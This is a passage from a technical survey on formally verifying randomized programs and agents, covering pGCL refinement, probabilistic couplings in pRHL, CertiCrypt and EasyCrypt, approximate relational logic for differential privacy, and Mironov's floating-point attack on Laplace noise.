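The new specification allows any probability of action 1 from 0.66 to 0.67. A program can therefore stop after four failed passes and take action 1 by default. This program uses at most eight fair bits and takes action 1 with probability 171/256, or about 0.668, so it refines the specification. The original program also refines the specification with imperfect bits, as long as each bit is 1 with a probability between 0.4975 and 0.5025, even if a scheduler picks the worst probability in that range for each flip. A quantilizer's designer could also specify a set of distributions, such as all those that give no action more than 1/q times its base probability.

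McIver and Morgan recommend using such sets to avoid a separate theory of approximate refinement. Once the tolerance is part of the specification, the ordinary rules apply, with no error term to track through the proof. But the designer must choose the tolerance in advance, and small tolerances accumulate over a series of decisions. If the exact agent draws independently with the same probabilities each time, it takes action 1 ten times in a row with probability 0.0173. The looser specification guarantees only 0.66 to the tenth power, or 0.0157, about 10 per cent less.

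### Related sets in statistics and in theories of learning

Statisticians used sets of distributions before programming theorists did, under the name of imprecise probability. Keimel and Plotkin extend the match between convex sets and healthy transformers to more general state spaces in *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (2017), and they point out the connection with imprecise probability in another paper. In Peter Walley's version of the theory, a lower prevision assigns each gamble the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. If the prices are coherent, each is the lowest average payoff over some convex set of distributions, just as wp(C, f) is the lowest average of f.

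The definitions differ in how they treat losses and endless runs. Walley's gambles can have negative payoffs and his distributions always have total weight 1, so adding a constant to every payoff raises the price by that constant. Expectations in pGCL are never negative, and if a program may run forever, adding a constant to every payoff raises the result by less than that constant. A program also has a separate set of distributions for each starting state. Walley's set represents a person's uncertainty, while a specification's set represents the implementer's freedom to choose.

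Infradistributions come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel for agents that may have no exact model of their environment. An infradistribution is also a convex set, but each of its members pairs a measure, whose total weight need not be 1, with a non-negative constant. The value of f is the lowest sum, over all these pairs, of f's integral under the measure and the constant. The constants record value from outcomes that an observation has since ruled out. They break the scaling condition, because doubling f does not double the constant. When all the constants are 0 and all the measures have total weight 1, the sets match those of pGCL programs that always terminate, at least for finitely many states.

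### The order of chance and open choices

A set of distributions over actions does not record what an opponent knew when choosing. For that, the model needs a joint distribution over the agent's draw and the opponent's choice, and the order of the two statements then matters. Hurd and colleagues show this with two programs. One flips a fair coin to set i to 0 or 1 and then sets j to 0 or 1 demonically, and the other does the same in reverse order:

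```
coin first:      i := 0 [1/2] i := 1;    j := 0 ⊓ j := 1
choice first:    j := 0 ⊓ j := 1;        i := 0 [1/2] i := 1
```

If the coin comes first, the demonic choice can always set j to the opposite of i, so the guaranteed probability that i equals j is 0. If the choice comes first, the coin matches j half the time whatever j is, so the guaranteed probability is 1/2. Similarly, an opponent trying to guess i always wins by guessing after seeing the flip, but wins only half the time by guessing before it.

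When the coin is flipped first, j can depend on i, so the program's set contains every joint distribution in which i is fair. Making the choice first leaves only the distributions in which i is also independent of j, which are a proper subset. Moving an open choice before a random draw is therefore a refinement, but moving it after the draw is not.

For programs without probabilities, the order makes no such difference. Running R and then choosing between S and T is equivalent to choosing between "R then S" and "R then T". Meinicke and Hayes (2006), in *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Action Systems and While-Loops*, trace several failures of familiar program transformations to the loss of this law. For probabilistic action systems, they had to replace the rule of forward simulation, a standard way to prove that a program still meets its specification after a change in how it represents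 its data. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (2024), one of the later logics for programs that interact, still needs specialized models because random and open choices do not compose in standard ways.

Because of this, an agent can fail to refine its specification even when its action probabilities are right. For example, if the specification has the opponent commit to a guess before the four-worlds agent draws its world, an implementation that draws the world earlier and stores it where the guess can depend on it does not refine the specification.

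### Refinement and secrecy

Open choices also cause trouble when a program must keep a secret. Suppose a program stores a secret bit in h and then sets a publicly visible bit l by demonic choice:

```
h := secret;   (l := 0 ⊓ l := 1)
```

The specification does not mention any link between l and h. But "l := h" is one way to make the open choice, so a program that publishes the secret is a valid refinement. Cock (2012) uses this example in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* and offers a two-part reply.

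A proof about the specification already allows for the leak. The logic assumes the worst choice, so the guaranteed probability that l differs from h is 0. Nobody could prove the specification secure and then lose that security through refinement. More generally, if a designer expresses security as a lower bound on the probability of ending in a secure state, every refinement keeps that bound by definition.

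Cock then models the attack with a probabilistic choice, so that there is a useful bound to prove. In the program

```
(h := 0 ⊓ h := 1);   (l := 0 [1/2] l := 1)
```

l is now an attacker's random guess at the secret. The guess is wrong with probability 1/2 for either value of h, and replacing it with "l := h" is no longer a refinement. An implementer may resolve the open choice of h in advance, but must leave the random guess as it is.

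This solution depends on how the attacker is modelled. A uniform guess suits an attacker who has learned nothing, but Cock's motivating example is a string comparison whose running time depends on how many leading characters of a guess are correct. An attacker who measures that time can improve the next guess, and the bound covers this only if the program text includes the measurement. Other researchers have changed the model itself so that it records what an observer could infer about hidden variables, and a refinement may not let the observer infer more.

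For an agent that acts at random, an exact specification prevents some leaks of private information. Suppose the four-worlds agent holds a private bit h that should not affect its action, and the specification gives action 1 probability 2/3 whether h is 0 or 1. Refinement applies to each starting state separately, so every implementation must use 2/3 in both cases, and seeing the action reveals nothing about h. A tolerance weakens this protection. If the specification allows any probability from 0.66 to 0.67, an implementation may use 0.66 when h is 0 and 0.67 when h is 1. An observer who saw about 24,000 such decisions could then infer h with about a 5% chance of error.

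### Machine-checked versions

Proofs in pGCL involve many small calculations, so they suit proof assistants. Hurd and colleagues formalized the language in one called HOL4. Their main theorem is that every pGCL command satisfies the healthiness conditions. The proof took 800 lines, and the hardest part was the sublinearity of loops. They also built a tool that works backwards through a program and needs only loop invariants from the user to do so. The tool proves what it can and leaves the remaining inequalities to the user.

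They tested it on the voting stage of Michael Rabin's mutual exclusion algorithm, which chooses one of several processors to enter a section of code that only one may run at a time. Each processor flips a fair coin until it gets heads, and the one that needed the most flips wins. Equivalently, every remaining processor drops out with probability 1/2 in each round. The vote succeeds if a round leaves exactly one processor, and fails if all the remaining processors drop out in the same round.

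With two processors, the probability x of success satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3. This is the same equation as for action 1 in the four-worlds program. With three processors, the probability is 5/7. Hurd and colleagues proved that it is at least 2/3 for any number of processors, whereas using a model checker requires fixing the number in advance. The hardest step was finding the invariants for the two nested loops.

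Their theorem establishes only partial correctness, which counts an endless run as meeting every specification, so it shows that the bound holds if the vote terminates. An agent that never acted would also pass a partial-correctness check of the four-worlds specification, so such a check needs a separate proof of termination. Morgan's variant rule gives that proof for the voting stage, because the number of remaining processors never rises and, while at least two remain, falls with probability at least 3/4 in each round.

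Cock formalized pGCL again in Isabelle, aiming to prove security properties of real systems. This version represents each program directly as an expectation transformer over Isabelle's ordinary real numbers, so existing proof automation works on it and users can easily add new program constructs. However, users must show in each proof that the constructs it uses are healthy, which Isabelle can do automatically for most programs. Cock also embedded the kind of program used in the L4.verified project, which had proved the functional correctness of the seL4 operating-system kernel. One proposed application was a randomized scheduler for seL4, where a probabilistic proof about the scheduler could use the project's existing theorem about the rest of the kernel.

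The 2025 edition of Cock's Isabelle development includes the refinement laws, the maximality theorem and rules for proving termination with probability 1. Neither the HOL4 paper nor Cock's 2012 paper includes a machine-checked proof that the transformers agree with the model in which programs produce sets of distributions. For that step, both rely on the handwritten proofs by Morgan, McIver and their colleagues.

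## 2009–2012: proving that two randomized programs have the same distribution

When a specification fixes every probability, proving that code refines it means proving that two programs have the same distribution. We can do this with the rules of pGCL by calculating the probability of each action in both programs. This takes two short equations for the four-worlds agent, but another agent may have thousands of actions, or may pass its sampled world to a planner too complicated for such calculations. Cryptographers developed a way to compare the two programs without calculating either distribution.

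### Why cryptographers compare programs

A proof that an encryption scheme is secure has to cover attackers whose code nobody knows, so cryptographers can't calculate how often an attack succeeds. Instead, they write the attack as a game, a short randomized program that runs the scheme with the attacker and records whether the attacker wins. They then change the game in small steps and show how much each step can affect the probability of winning. In the last game, either that probability is obvious or winning would mean solving a problem that researchers believe to be hard.

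These proofs grew long, and some published ones turned out to be wrong. Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella Béguelin (2009), in *Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs*, called cryptographic proofs "essentially unverifiable" and moved them into the proof assistant Coq with a framework called CertiCrypt. Zanella Béguelin (2010), in *Formal Certification of Game-Based Cryptographic Proofs*, describes the framework in full and follows Victor Shoup in dividing the steps of a game-based proof into three kinds. Some rely on an assumption that a problem is hard, and others on an argument that two games behave identically unless a rare failure occurs. The rest, called bridging steps, rewrite a game's code without changing anything the attacker can observe.

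CertiCrypt justifies bridging steps with probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL), which extends a logic that Nick Benton published in 2004 for comparing two deterministic programs. Replacing an agent's ideal sampler with real code is the same kind of step, except that the agent's environment takes the place of the attacker.

### Couplings

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes in which the first member of each pair follows the first distribution and the second member follows the second. Two fair coins have many couplings, including ones in which they always agree, always disagree, or land independently. The programs share no randomness when they run. The coupling exists only in the proof, and the person writing the proof is free to choose it.

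Any two distributions with total probability 1 have at least the independent coupling, so the existence of a coupling proves very little. A coupling is useful when every pair of outcomes with positive probability satisfies some chosen relation. If that relation is equality, the two distributions must be the same. In a table of the coupling, with a row for each outcome of the first program and a column for each outcome of the second, only the diagonal entries can be positive. An outcome's row total is its probability under the first distribution, and its column total is its probability under the second. Both totals equal the same diagonal entry, so the two probabilities are equal. Hsu (2017), in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, proves this and its converse, that equal distributions always have such a coupling.

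Probability theorists had long used couplings in pencil-and-paper proofs. pRHL was based on a construction that computer scientists used to compare probabilistic transition systems, and *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) pointed out that this construction was "coupling in disguise".

### The judgement and its rules

A statement in pRHL, called a judgement, has the form

```
C ~ D : Pre ⇒ Post
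```

Here C and D are programs, Pre is a relation between their starting states, and Post is a relation between their final states. The judgement holds if, for every pair of starting states that satisfies Pre, the two output distributions have a coupling in which every possible pair of final states satisfies Post. For an agent, C could be the code and D the ideal sampler. Pre would require both to start with the same history, and Post would require both to choose the same action. A single judgement then covers the policy's distribution for every history.

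The rules build a coupling while stepping through the two programs together. The main ones are as follows.

| Step | What the proof must supply |
|---|---|
| Both programs draw a value | A one-to-one matching between the possible values of the two draws, in which matched values have equal probability and satisfy Post |
| Both programs run one part, then another | An intermediate relation that the first parts establish and the second parts start from |
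| Both programs reach a conditional | A reason why both tests have the same result, and a proof for each pair of corresponding branches |
| Both programs reach a loop | An invariant relation that makes both loop tests agree and that one pass of each body preserves |
| One program moves while the other waits | A proof that Post holds for every value the moving program might draw, and if it runs a loop, a proof that the loop terminates with probability 1 |

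A cipher is a short example. The first program draws a fair bit k and returns the exclusive-or of k and a secret bit s. The exclusive-or is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The second program draws a fair bit and returns it. Hsu pairs the two draws so that they are equal if s is 0 and opposite if s is 1. The programs then always return the same bit, so the cipher's output is a fair bit for either value of s and reveals nothing about s. Similarly, an agent with an unreliable source of bits can get fair bits by taking the exclusive-or of each unreliable bit and an independent fair one, however biased the source is.

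The loop rule is flexible because it requires the two tests to agree only under the chosen coupling. For example, two copies of the four-worlds program often stop after different numbers of passes when run separately, but they always stop after the same number if the proof couples their bits to be equal.

A coupling can exist only between distributions with the same total probability, so a program that sometimes runs forever is never equivalent to an ideal sampler that always acts.

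Two judgements about the same pair of programs can't always be merged into one. Zanella Béguelin compares a program that draws two fair bits, x and y, with a program that draws x and copies it into y. One coupling makes x agree across the two programs and another makes y agree, but no coupling does both, because x and y are always equal in the second program and only half the time in the first. Separate proofs about each bit would both succeed, so they wouldn't reveal the copying, which is the same fault that made the four-worlds agent take action 1 every time.

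### Proving the four-worlds agent equal to a coin

The ideal sampler for the four-worlds agent is a coin that gives action 1 with probability 2/3. A natural halfway point is a program that draws one of the three remaining worlds directly:

```
coin:     action := 1 [2/3] action := 2

three:    w := uniform {0, 1, 2}
          if w ≤ 1 then action := 1 else action := 2
```

The sampling rule in the table can't relate these programs, because the coin has two outcomes and w has three, so no one-to-one matching exists. Zanella Béguelin meets the same problem when comparing a fair bit with the remainder when a number drawn from 0 to 3 is divided by 2. A more general rule solves this by matching each value of one draw with a set of values of the other. The sets must not overlap, must together cover every value, and must each have the same total probability as the value matched with them. Here action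 1 is matched with worlds 0 and 1, with probability 2/3, and action 2 with world 2, with probability 1/3. In effect, the proof splits the coin's more likely side into two equal parts. The conditional in the second program then runs as a one-sided step and sets the same action as the coin.

It remains to relate the agent to the program `three`. The agent may draw bits on many passes, while `three` draws only once, so the proof needs another program in between. This one retries like the agent but draws the world and the decision to retry separately:

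```
retrying:   go := true
            while go do
                w := uniform {0, 1, 2}
                r := uniform {0, 1, 2, 3}
                go := (r = 3)
            if w ≤ 1 then action := 1 else action := 2
```

The proof treats all the draws in a pass as a single draw, so a pass of the agent has four equally likely results and a pass of `retrying` has twelve. It matches each of the agent's worlds 0, 1 and 2 with the three results in which w equals that world and r is below 3. It matches world 3 with the three results in which r is 3. Each set of three results has probability 3/12, or 1/4, as the general sampling rule requires. Under this coupling both loops always stop together, and w equals the agent's world when they do. The loop rule therefore applies, and both programs end with the same action.

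The next step moves the draw of w to after the loop. This is safe because only the last w matters, and w doesn't affect when the loop stops. CertiCrypt's rule for such moves reduces the proof to a single pass of the loop. Drawing r and then w must have the same effect as drawing w twice and then r. It does, since both sequences end with a fresh w and a fresh r.

The remaining loop changes only r and go, which nothing reads afterwards. Like the agent's own loop, it terminates with probability 1, so the one-sided rule can remove it, leaving the program `three`. Chaining the steps proves that the agent and the coin choose actions with the same distribution.

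This proof is much longer than solving x = 1/2 + x/4, but only the comparison between `three` and the coin depends on which action goes with which world. The other steps prove that the retry loop is interchangeable with a uniform draw from three worlds. They remain valid if the last line is replaced by a large planner that computes the best action for the sampled world, as long as the planner doesn't read the loop's working variables. The same planner then runs on the same world in both programs, so these steps don't depend on how it works.

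### Where the coupling rules need help

Loops that run for different numbers of passes don't fit the loop rule directly. Hsu handles them by splitting one loop into two consecutive loops, the first of which runs in step with the other program's loop. For example, the bounded version of the four-worlds program takes action 1 by default after four failed passes. To compare it with the original, the proof splits the original's loop into its first four passes and any later ones. It couples the bits of both programs to be equal for the first four passes, then lets the original finish alone. Either the programs have already agreed on an action or the bounded one has defaulted to action 1, so whenever the original takes action 1, the bounded one does too. A CertiCrypt rule turns an implication of this kind into an inequality between probabilities, which shows that the bounded program takes action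 1 with probability at least 2/3.

Draws that happen at different times are harder to couple, because the coupling rules pair up draws as the two programs reach them. Cryptographic proofs often involve such draws, since they replace a random value chosen in advance with one chosen when the attacker first asks for it. Zanella Béguelin gives separate rules for moving random draws past other code, including the loop rule used above. A draw can even move past the attacker's code, as long as the attacker can't read or write the variable that holds it. Logics from the 2020s directly couple draws made at different times.

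That proviso also makes CertiCrypt better than pGCL's demonic choice for modelling an opponent who guesses the four-worlds agent's action after the draw but can't see it. CertiCrypt treats the opponent as an unknown program with a fixed list of variables it may use. If the list leaves out the agent's draw, moving the draw to after the guess changes nothing, and the agent escapes with probability at least 1/3 in either order.

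The rules also assume that each draw has a finite or countable set of possible values, so they don't cover Thompson's failure rates, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Hsu expects most of the results to carry over, however. The equality must be exact, so, as with refinement, the proof fails if the agent's bits are even slightly biased. Approximate versions of the logic followed from 2012 onwards.

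### Adding statements about one program

An equality judgement shows that the agent acts like the coin, but the coin's probabilities have to be known separately. Numbers matter most when two programs are equal except after a rare failure. CertiCrypt includes a lemma that, in this case, the probabilities of an event in the two programs differ by at most the probability of the failure. For the bounded four-worlds program, the failure is four unsuccessful passes in a row, which has probability 1/256, so the chance of action 1 differs from 2/3 by at most 1/256. The relational argument shows that the programs agree unless the failure occurs, and a separate logic for single programs bounds the probability of failure. That logic proves upper bounds on average values, much as Park induction does in pGCL.

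*Proving uniformity and independence by self-composition and coupling* (2017) develops the approach of comparing a program with itself to learn about its probabilities. In two copies of the four-worlds loop, we can couple each pass so that world 0 in one copy is matched with world 2 in the other, world 2 with world 0, and worlds 1 and 3 with themselves. This matching is one-to-one, so the basic sampling rule is enough. The loops stop together, and the first copy ends in world 0 exactly when the second ends in world 2, so those worlds are equally likely. The same argument works for any two of the three worlds in which the loop can end. Since the loop terminates with probability 1, each of the three has probability 1/3.

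EasyCrypt made such proofs easier to write. *Computer-Aided Security Proofs for the Working Cryptographer* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2011) presented its first version, in which the user wrote a sketch consisting of the games and some hints. Automated solvers for logical formulas checked the sketch, and the tool compiled it into a proof that CertiCrypt could verify. *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) listed encryption schemes, digital signatures, hash functions and modes of using block ciphers among the systems verified with EasyCrypt.

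The tool has since become an interactive proof assistant with four logics, which its reference manual, EasyCrypt (2024), describes. One is pRHL, a second deals with the probability that a single program ends in a state satisfying some condition, and a third deals with conditions that hold after every run. The fourth, the ambient logic, handles general mathematics and connects the other three. For the four-worlds agent, a user could prove in pRHL that the agent and the coin always choose equal actions under some coupling. The `byequiv` command reduces the claim that both programs take action 1 with equal probability to that judgement. The user could then prove in the single-program probability logic that the coin takes action 1 with probability 2/3, and combine the two facts in the ambient logic. A user can also calculate the retry loop's probabilities directly and convert the result into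 a pRHL judgement.

### What the designer of an agent gets

If a designer proves that, from equal histories, the code and the ideal sampler choose equal actions under some coupling, then every property of the ideal sampler's action distribution also holds for the code's. Properties carry over in the same way when code refines an exact specification.

The result also extends from one decision to a whole run. If the environment responds only to the agent's actions, equal histories lead to equal responses under the coupling, so "both histories are equal" is an invariant of the loop in which agent and environment take turns. The complete histories therefore have the same distribution, whatever the environment's code is. Each step is exact, so no error builds up over a long run, whereas the tolerances in the previous section accumulate. A bound on the ideal policy's regret in a given environment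 applies unchanged to the agent's code.

The guarantee covers only the variables that the postcondition mentions. A postcondition that mentions only the action doesn't distinguish the r sampler, started with p = 2/3, from the four-worlds program. But the r sampler takes action 1 after an odd number of flips and action 2 after an even number, so an opponent who could time it precisely would know the action before the agent took it. The four-worlds program doesn't have this problem if every pass takes the same time, because the number of passes is independent of the world it finally draws. To rule out such a leak, the designer has to record the number of flips in a variable and include that variable in the postcondition.

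## 2012–2017: approximate equality, and why the choice of distance matters

With a limit of four passes, the four-worlds program takes action 1 with a probability only 1/768 above the specified 2/3, but it fails both exact refinement and exact pRHL. Most real samplers have the same problem, because they stop early, use slightly biased bits or round their arithmetic. The designer then has to prove that the code's distribution is close to the specified one. The value of that proof depends on how closeness is measured, because the same error can be negligible by one measure and infinite by another.

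### Three measures of error

Let P be the specified distribution over actions and Q the distribution that the code produces. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between P(E) and Q(E) over all events E. It is also the lowest probability of disagreement under any coupling of P and Q. For the bounded four-worlds program, this distance is 1/768.

A ratio bound of ε means that Q(E) ≤ e^ε·P(E) for every event E, and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε. The bounded program's largest ratio is 256/255, for action 2, so its ε is about 0.0039. Many proofs use a looser (ε, δ) bound, Q(E) ≤ e^ε·P(E) + δ, which adds a fixed allowance δ. Setting ε to 0 bounds total variation by δ, and setting δ to 0 gives the ratio bound.

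The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is the average of ln(Q(a)/P(a)) over actions a drawn from Q. It is about 0.0000038 for the bounded program.

These measures give different guarantees about cost. Suppose each action has a cost between 0 and C, and the ideal agent's expected cost is c. If the total variation distance is d, some coupling of the code and the ideal agent makes them choose different actions with probability d. Their costs differ only when their actions do, and then by at most C, so the code's expected cost is within C·d of c.

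The expected cost is the integral, over levels t from 0 to C, of the probability that the cost exceeds t. An (ε, δ) bound applies at every level because "the cost exceeds t" is an event, so the expected cost is at most e^ε·c + δ·C. With a pure ratio bound, the δ·C term disappears, and the guarantee holds even if the cost has no upper limit. KL divergence gives a cost bound through Pinsker's inequality, by which a divergence of k implies a total variation distance of at most √(k/2).

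| Bound on each decision | Expected cost of one decision | Bound on a history of n decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation d | at most c + C·d | n·d |
| (ε, δ) bound | at most e^ε·c + δ·C | (n·ε, n·δ) |
| Ratio bound ε | at most e^ε·c, whatever C is | n·ε |
| KL divergence k | at most c + C·√(k/2) | n·k |

The choice of distance matters when an action is rare but disastrous. Suppose the ideal agent takes such an action with probability one in a billion, the code takes it with probability one in a million, and the action causes a loss C of one billion. The expected loss rises from 1 to 1,000. The total variation distance is only about 0.000001 and the KL divergence about 0.000006, so both look harmless to a designer who doesn't know how large C is. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1,000, which makes the problem clear even to that designer.

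A ratio bound is the strongest of the three guarantees. It limits the KL divergence to ε, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest of them. A small KL divergence in turn limits total variation. Neither implication holds in reverse. If the code can take an action that the specification rules out, the ratio and the KL divergence are both infinite, however rare the action is.

Over many decisions, though, KL divergence can give the best bound. After 1,000 decisions by the bounded four-worlds program, the total variation bound is 1.3, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. The ratio bound allows a factor of about 50. The KL divergence is only 0.0038, which by Pinsker's inequality implies a total variation distance of at most 0.044 for the whole history.

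### A relational logic with an error budget

The first relational logic to track a ratio bound came from research on privacy. A program that answers questions about a database is differentially private if it behaves almost the same whether or not any one person's record is included. More precisely, its output distributions on any two databases that differ in one record must satisfy an (ε, δ) bound.

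In 2012, Barthe, Köpf and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Relational Reasoning for Differential Privacy*, extended pRHL to prove such bounds. They called the new logic apRHL, for approximate pRHL, and built it into CertiPriv, an extension of CertiCrypt. A privacy proof compares a program with itself on two inputs, but apRHL, like pRHL, can also compare an agent's code with an ideal sampler. Its judgement adds two error terms to the one in pRHL:

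```
C ~(ε, δ) D : Pre ⇒ Post
```

If Post is equality, the judgement holds when every pair of starting states that satisfies Pre leads to output distributions within the (ε, δ) bound, in both directions. Barthe and colleagues write α for e^ε and measure error by α-distance. For a function f with values between 0 and 1, let a and b be its averages under the two distributions. The α-distance is the largest value of a − αb, b − αa or 0 over all such f. Setting f to the cost divided by C gives the expected-cost inequality for (ε, δ) bounds.

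For other postconditions, the judgement requires an approximate coupling. This is a joint distribution in which every pair satisfies Post, but whose marginals may fall short of the programs' real distributions by an α-distance of at most δ. We can couple the bounded four-worlds program with the ideal coin by matching equal actions as far as possible. This matches 512/768 of the probability on action 1 and 255/768 on action 2, leaving 1/768 unmatched. We can account for this shortfall with either δ = 1/768 and ε = 0, or e^ε = 256/255 and δ = 0.

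The main rules keep account of the error.

| Step | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| Both programs draw a value, and Post says the values are equal | Any (ε, δ) that bounds the α-distance between the two draws |
| A part with error (ε₁, δ₁), then a part with error (ε₂, δ₂) | (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) |
| A loop of at most n passes, each with error (ε, δ) | (n·ε, n·δ) |
| A comparison through a program in the middle | ε₁ + ε₂, with δ equal to the larger of δ₁ + e^ε₁·δ₂ and δ₂ + e^ε₂·δ₁ |

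Suppose the bounded four-worlds program runs on bits that are 1 with probability 0.5001. Each biased bit matches a fair one with ε of about 0.0002. A pass uses two bits and there are at most four passes, so the rules for sequences and loops give a total ε of 0.0016 compared with the same program on fair bits. The fair-bit program matches the ideal coin with ε = 0 and δ = 1/768. By the last rule, the biased code then matches the ideal coin with ε of about 0.0016 and δ of about 0.0013.

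This bound is safe but loose. The bias changes the probability of each action by a factor of less than 1.00013, so the rules overestimate its effect more than tenfold. They count the bias in all eight bits, even though the program usually stops after two. The loop rule also requires a fixed limit on the number of passes, so it doesn't cover the original program.

Barthe and colleagues give a finer loop rule for loops whose passes have different privacy losses. They apply it to an algorithm that puts the n vertices of a graph in a random order while hiding whether any particular edge exists. Each pass draws a vertex with probability proportional to its number of remaining edges plus a weight, which grows as the algorithm proceeds. The proof compares two graphs that differ only in an edge between vertices t and u. Before the algorithm draws t or u, each pass has a small loss in one direction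 of the comparison and none in the other, and these losses add up to at most ε. The pass that draws t or u has a loss of at most ε/4, but only in the other direction. After that pass the remaining graphs are identical, so later passes add no loss. The total bound is therefore ε, whereas the simple loop rule would count ε/4 for every pass, or n·ε/4 altogether.

CertiPriv also includes the first machine-checked proof of the exponential mechanism, which draws an outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Many learning agents choose actions this way. Suppose an agent multiplies each score by β before taking the exponential, and its code computes every score to within h. Then each exponential is off by a factor of at most e^(βh), and so is their sum. The agent divides each exponential by the sum to get the action probabilities, which therefore satisfy a ratio bound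 of 2βh for any number of actions.

*Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) shows how to prove these bounds without a relational logic. It combines the two runs into a single program and tracks the error budget in an ordinary specification of that program. This approach can prove everything that the core rules of apRHL can, and it works with existing verification tools.

### Paying only for the draws that matter

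The original apRHL's sampling rule makes the two draws equal and adds the difference between their distributions to the bound being proved. *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) extends the logic so that a proof can use other relations between draws, some of which add less to the bound. Its main examples use Laplace noise, which is symmetric about a centre and becomes exponentially less likely farther from it. In the whole-number version that *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* describes, a draw with centre m equals z with probability proportional to exp(−ε·|z − m|).

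Suppose two programs draw z₁ and z₂ with centres m₁ and m₂. Requiring z₂ = z₁ + k adds ε·|k + m₁ − m₂| to the approximation bound, because that is the most by which the two exponents can differ. Making the draws equal (k = 0) therefore adds ε·|m₁ − m₂|, while making the noise equal, so that the draws differ by exactly as much as their centres (k = m₂ − m₁), adds nothing.

The Above Threshold algorithm shows how much this can save. It adds noise to a threshold and to each of a series of numbers, and returns the position of the first noisy number that reaches the noisy threshold. Consider two runs in which each number differs by at most 1. The obvious proof pays for every number the algorithm examines. A better one fixes a position i and proves only that if the first run returns i, so does the second. If the threshold noise has parameter ε/2 and the other noise has parameter ε/4, the proof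 goes as follows:

1. Make the second run's noisy threshold exactly 1 higher than the first's. This costs ε/2.
2. Give every number before position i the same noise in both runs. This is free. A number below the first threshold can rise by at most 1 in the second run, so it stays below the second threshold.
3. Make the second run's noisy number at position i exactly 1 higher than the first's. This costs at most 2·ε/4, or ε/2. If the first number reaches its threshold, the second does too.

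The total error is ε, however many numbers come before position i. Each position needs a different coupling, but the proof can keep these couplings separate. *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) calls the rule that combines the position-by-position judgements the key tool for going beyond the standard theorems about adding up errors. The same guarantee holds for an agent that takes the first option whose noisy score passes a noisy threshold. If its code computes every score to within 1, the probability of each choice changes by a factor of at most e^ε, even with a million options.

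### Mironov's attack on floating-point noise

All these proofs are about mathematical distributions. The original apRHL covered only discrete ones, and *Approximate Relational Hoare Logic for Continuous Random Samplings* (2016) extended it to continuous ones. But as *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) points out, a finite computer cannot represent a sample from a continuous distribution. Programs usually use floating-point numbers instead, which have a fixed number of significant digits.

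*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that this substitution can destroy a ratio bound. The standard way to hide an individual's contribution to a count is to add Laplace noise of scale λ. If one person can change the count by at most 1, the exact mathematical mechanism has a ratio bound of 1/λ. The textbook sampler draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns λ·ln(U) with a random sign.

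In floating-point arithmetic, U usually comes from a grid of evenly spaced numbers, such as the multiples of 2^−53 in Python. The logarithm spaces these values unevenly, so several values of U can give the same output while other representable outputs never occur. Adding the true count shifts these gaps, so the program can produce different sets of outputs for a count of 0 and a count of 1. With λ = 3, for example, Mironov found two adjacent representable numbers just above 1.5, one of which could occur only with a count of 0 and the other only with a count of 1.

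Mironov calculated how often the output for one count was impossible for the other. The ratio of such an output's probabilities under the two counts is infinite, and the output reveals with certainty which count produced it. For counts of 0 and 1, this happened close to 100% of the time at small noise scales and at least 35% of the time for every λ up to 3. Even with λ equal to a million and counts of 100 and 101, where the theoretical ε is one in a million, a single output ruled out one of the counts almost 40% of the time.

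The two output distributions are therefore also far apart in total variation. In theory the distance is about 0.0000005, but in the program it is close to 0.4 or higher, because some event has that probability for one count and probability 0 for the other. The program gets the size of the noise almost right, so the average and a histogram of its outputs would look normal.

Mironov turned the flaw into an attack on PINQ, a system for private database queries. The attacker queries the number of records that start with each possible character. Each noisy answer rules out about 40% of the wrong counts, so repeated queries leave only the true one. The attacker then adds another character to each prefix that occurs and repeats the process until all the records are recovered. The attack reconstructed a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total theoretical ε below one in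 a million. The other three general-purpose systems available at the time used the same kind of sampler and were also vulnerable.

Two simple repairs fail. The first rounds the noise to a multiple of 2^−32 before adding it, but then two true answers that differ by 2^−33 have no possible outputs in common. The second lets the noise take every floating-point value, but floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near 0. Adding noise to a true answer of 0 can therefore give very finely spaced results between 0 and 1/2, while adding it to 1 gives only multiples of 2^−53 in that range.

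Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, limits the true answer to the range from −B to B and adds the noise. It then rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of the smallest power of 2 that is at least λ, and limits the result to the same range. The possible outputs are now the same for every input, and rounding moves a result by less than λ. The proof shows that the ratio of each output's probability in the program to its probability under exact arithmetic is very close to 1. The mechanism's ratio bound is 1/λ + 2^−49·B/λ if B is between λ and 2^46·λ. With λ = 1 and B = 1,000, the extra term is less than two trillionths.

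The proof assumes that the machine rounds every basic operation and logarithm correctly, and that U takes each floating-point value between 0 and 1 with probability proportional to the spacing there. Mironov also notes that algorithms using whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic are immune to the attack. Several later verified samplers avoid floating-point numbers for this reason.

Sampling errors affect an agent less if it reveals only its action. A Thompson sampler, for example, may draw a floating-point success rate for each action, choose the action with the highest rate, and discard the rates. Barthe and colleagues prove that applying the same processing to the outputs of two distributions never increases the α-distance between them. Processing can also greatly reduce the distance, so the action probabilities may be almost correct even when the sampled rates are far from the ideal ones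 in total variation. A proof that requires the floating-point and ideal programs to draw equal rates would fail, but one that requires only that corresponding rates be within a small distance h can succeed. The programs can then choose different actions only if the ideal program's two highest rates are within 2h of each other.

### Quantitative relational logics

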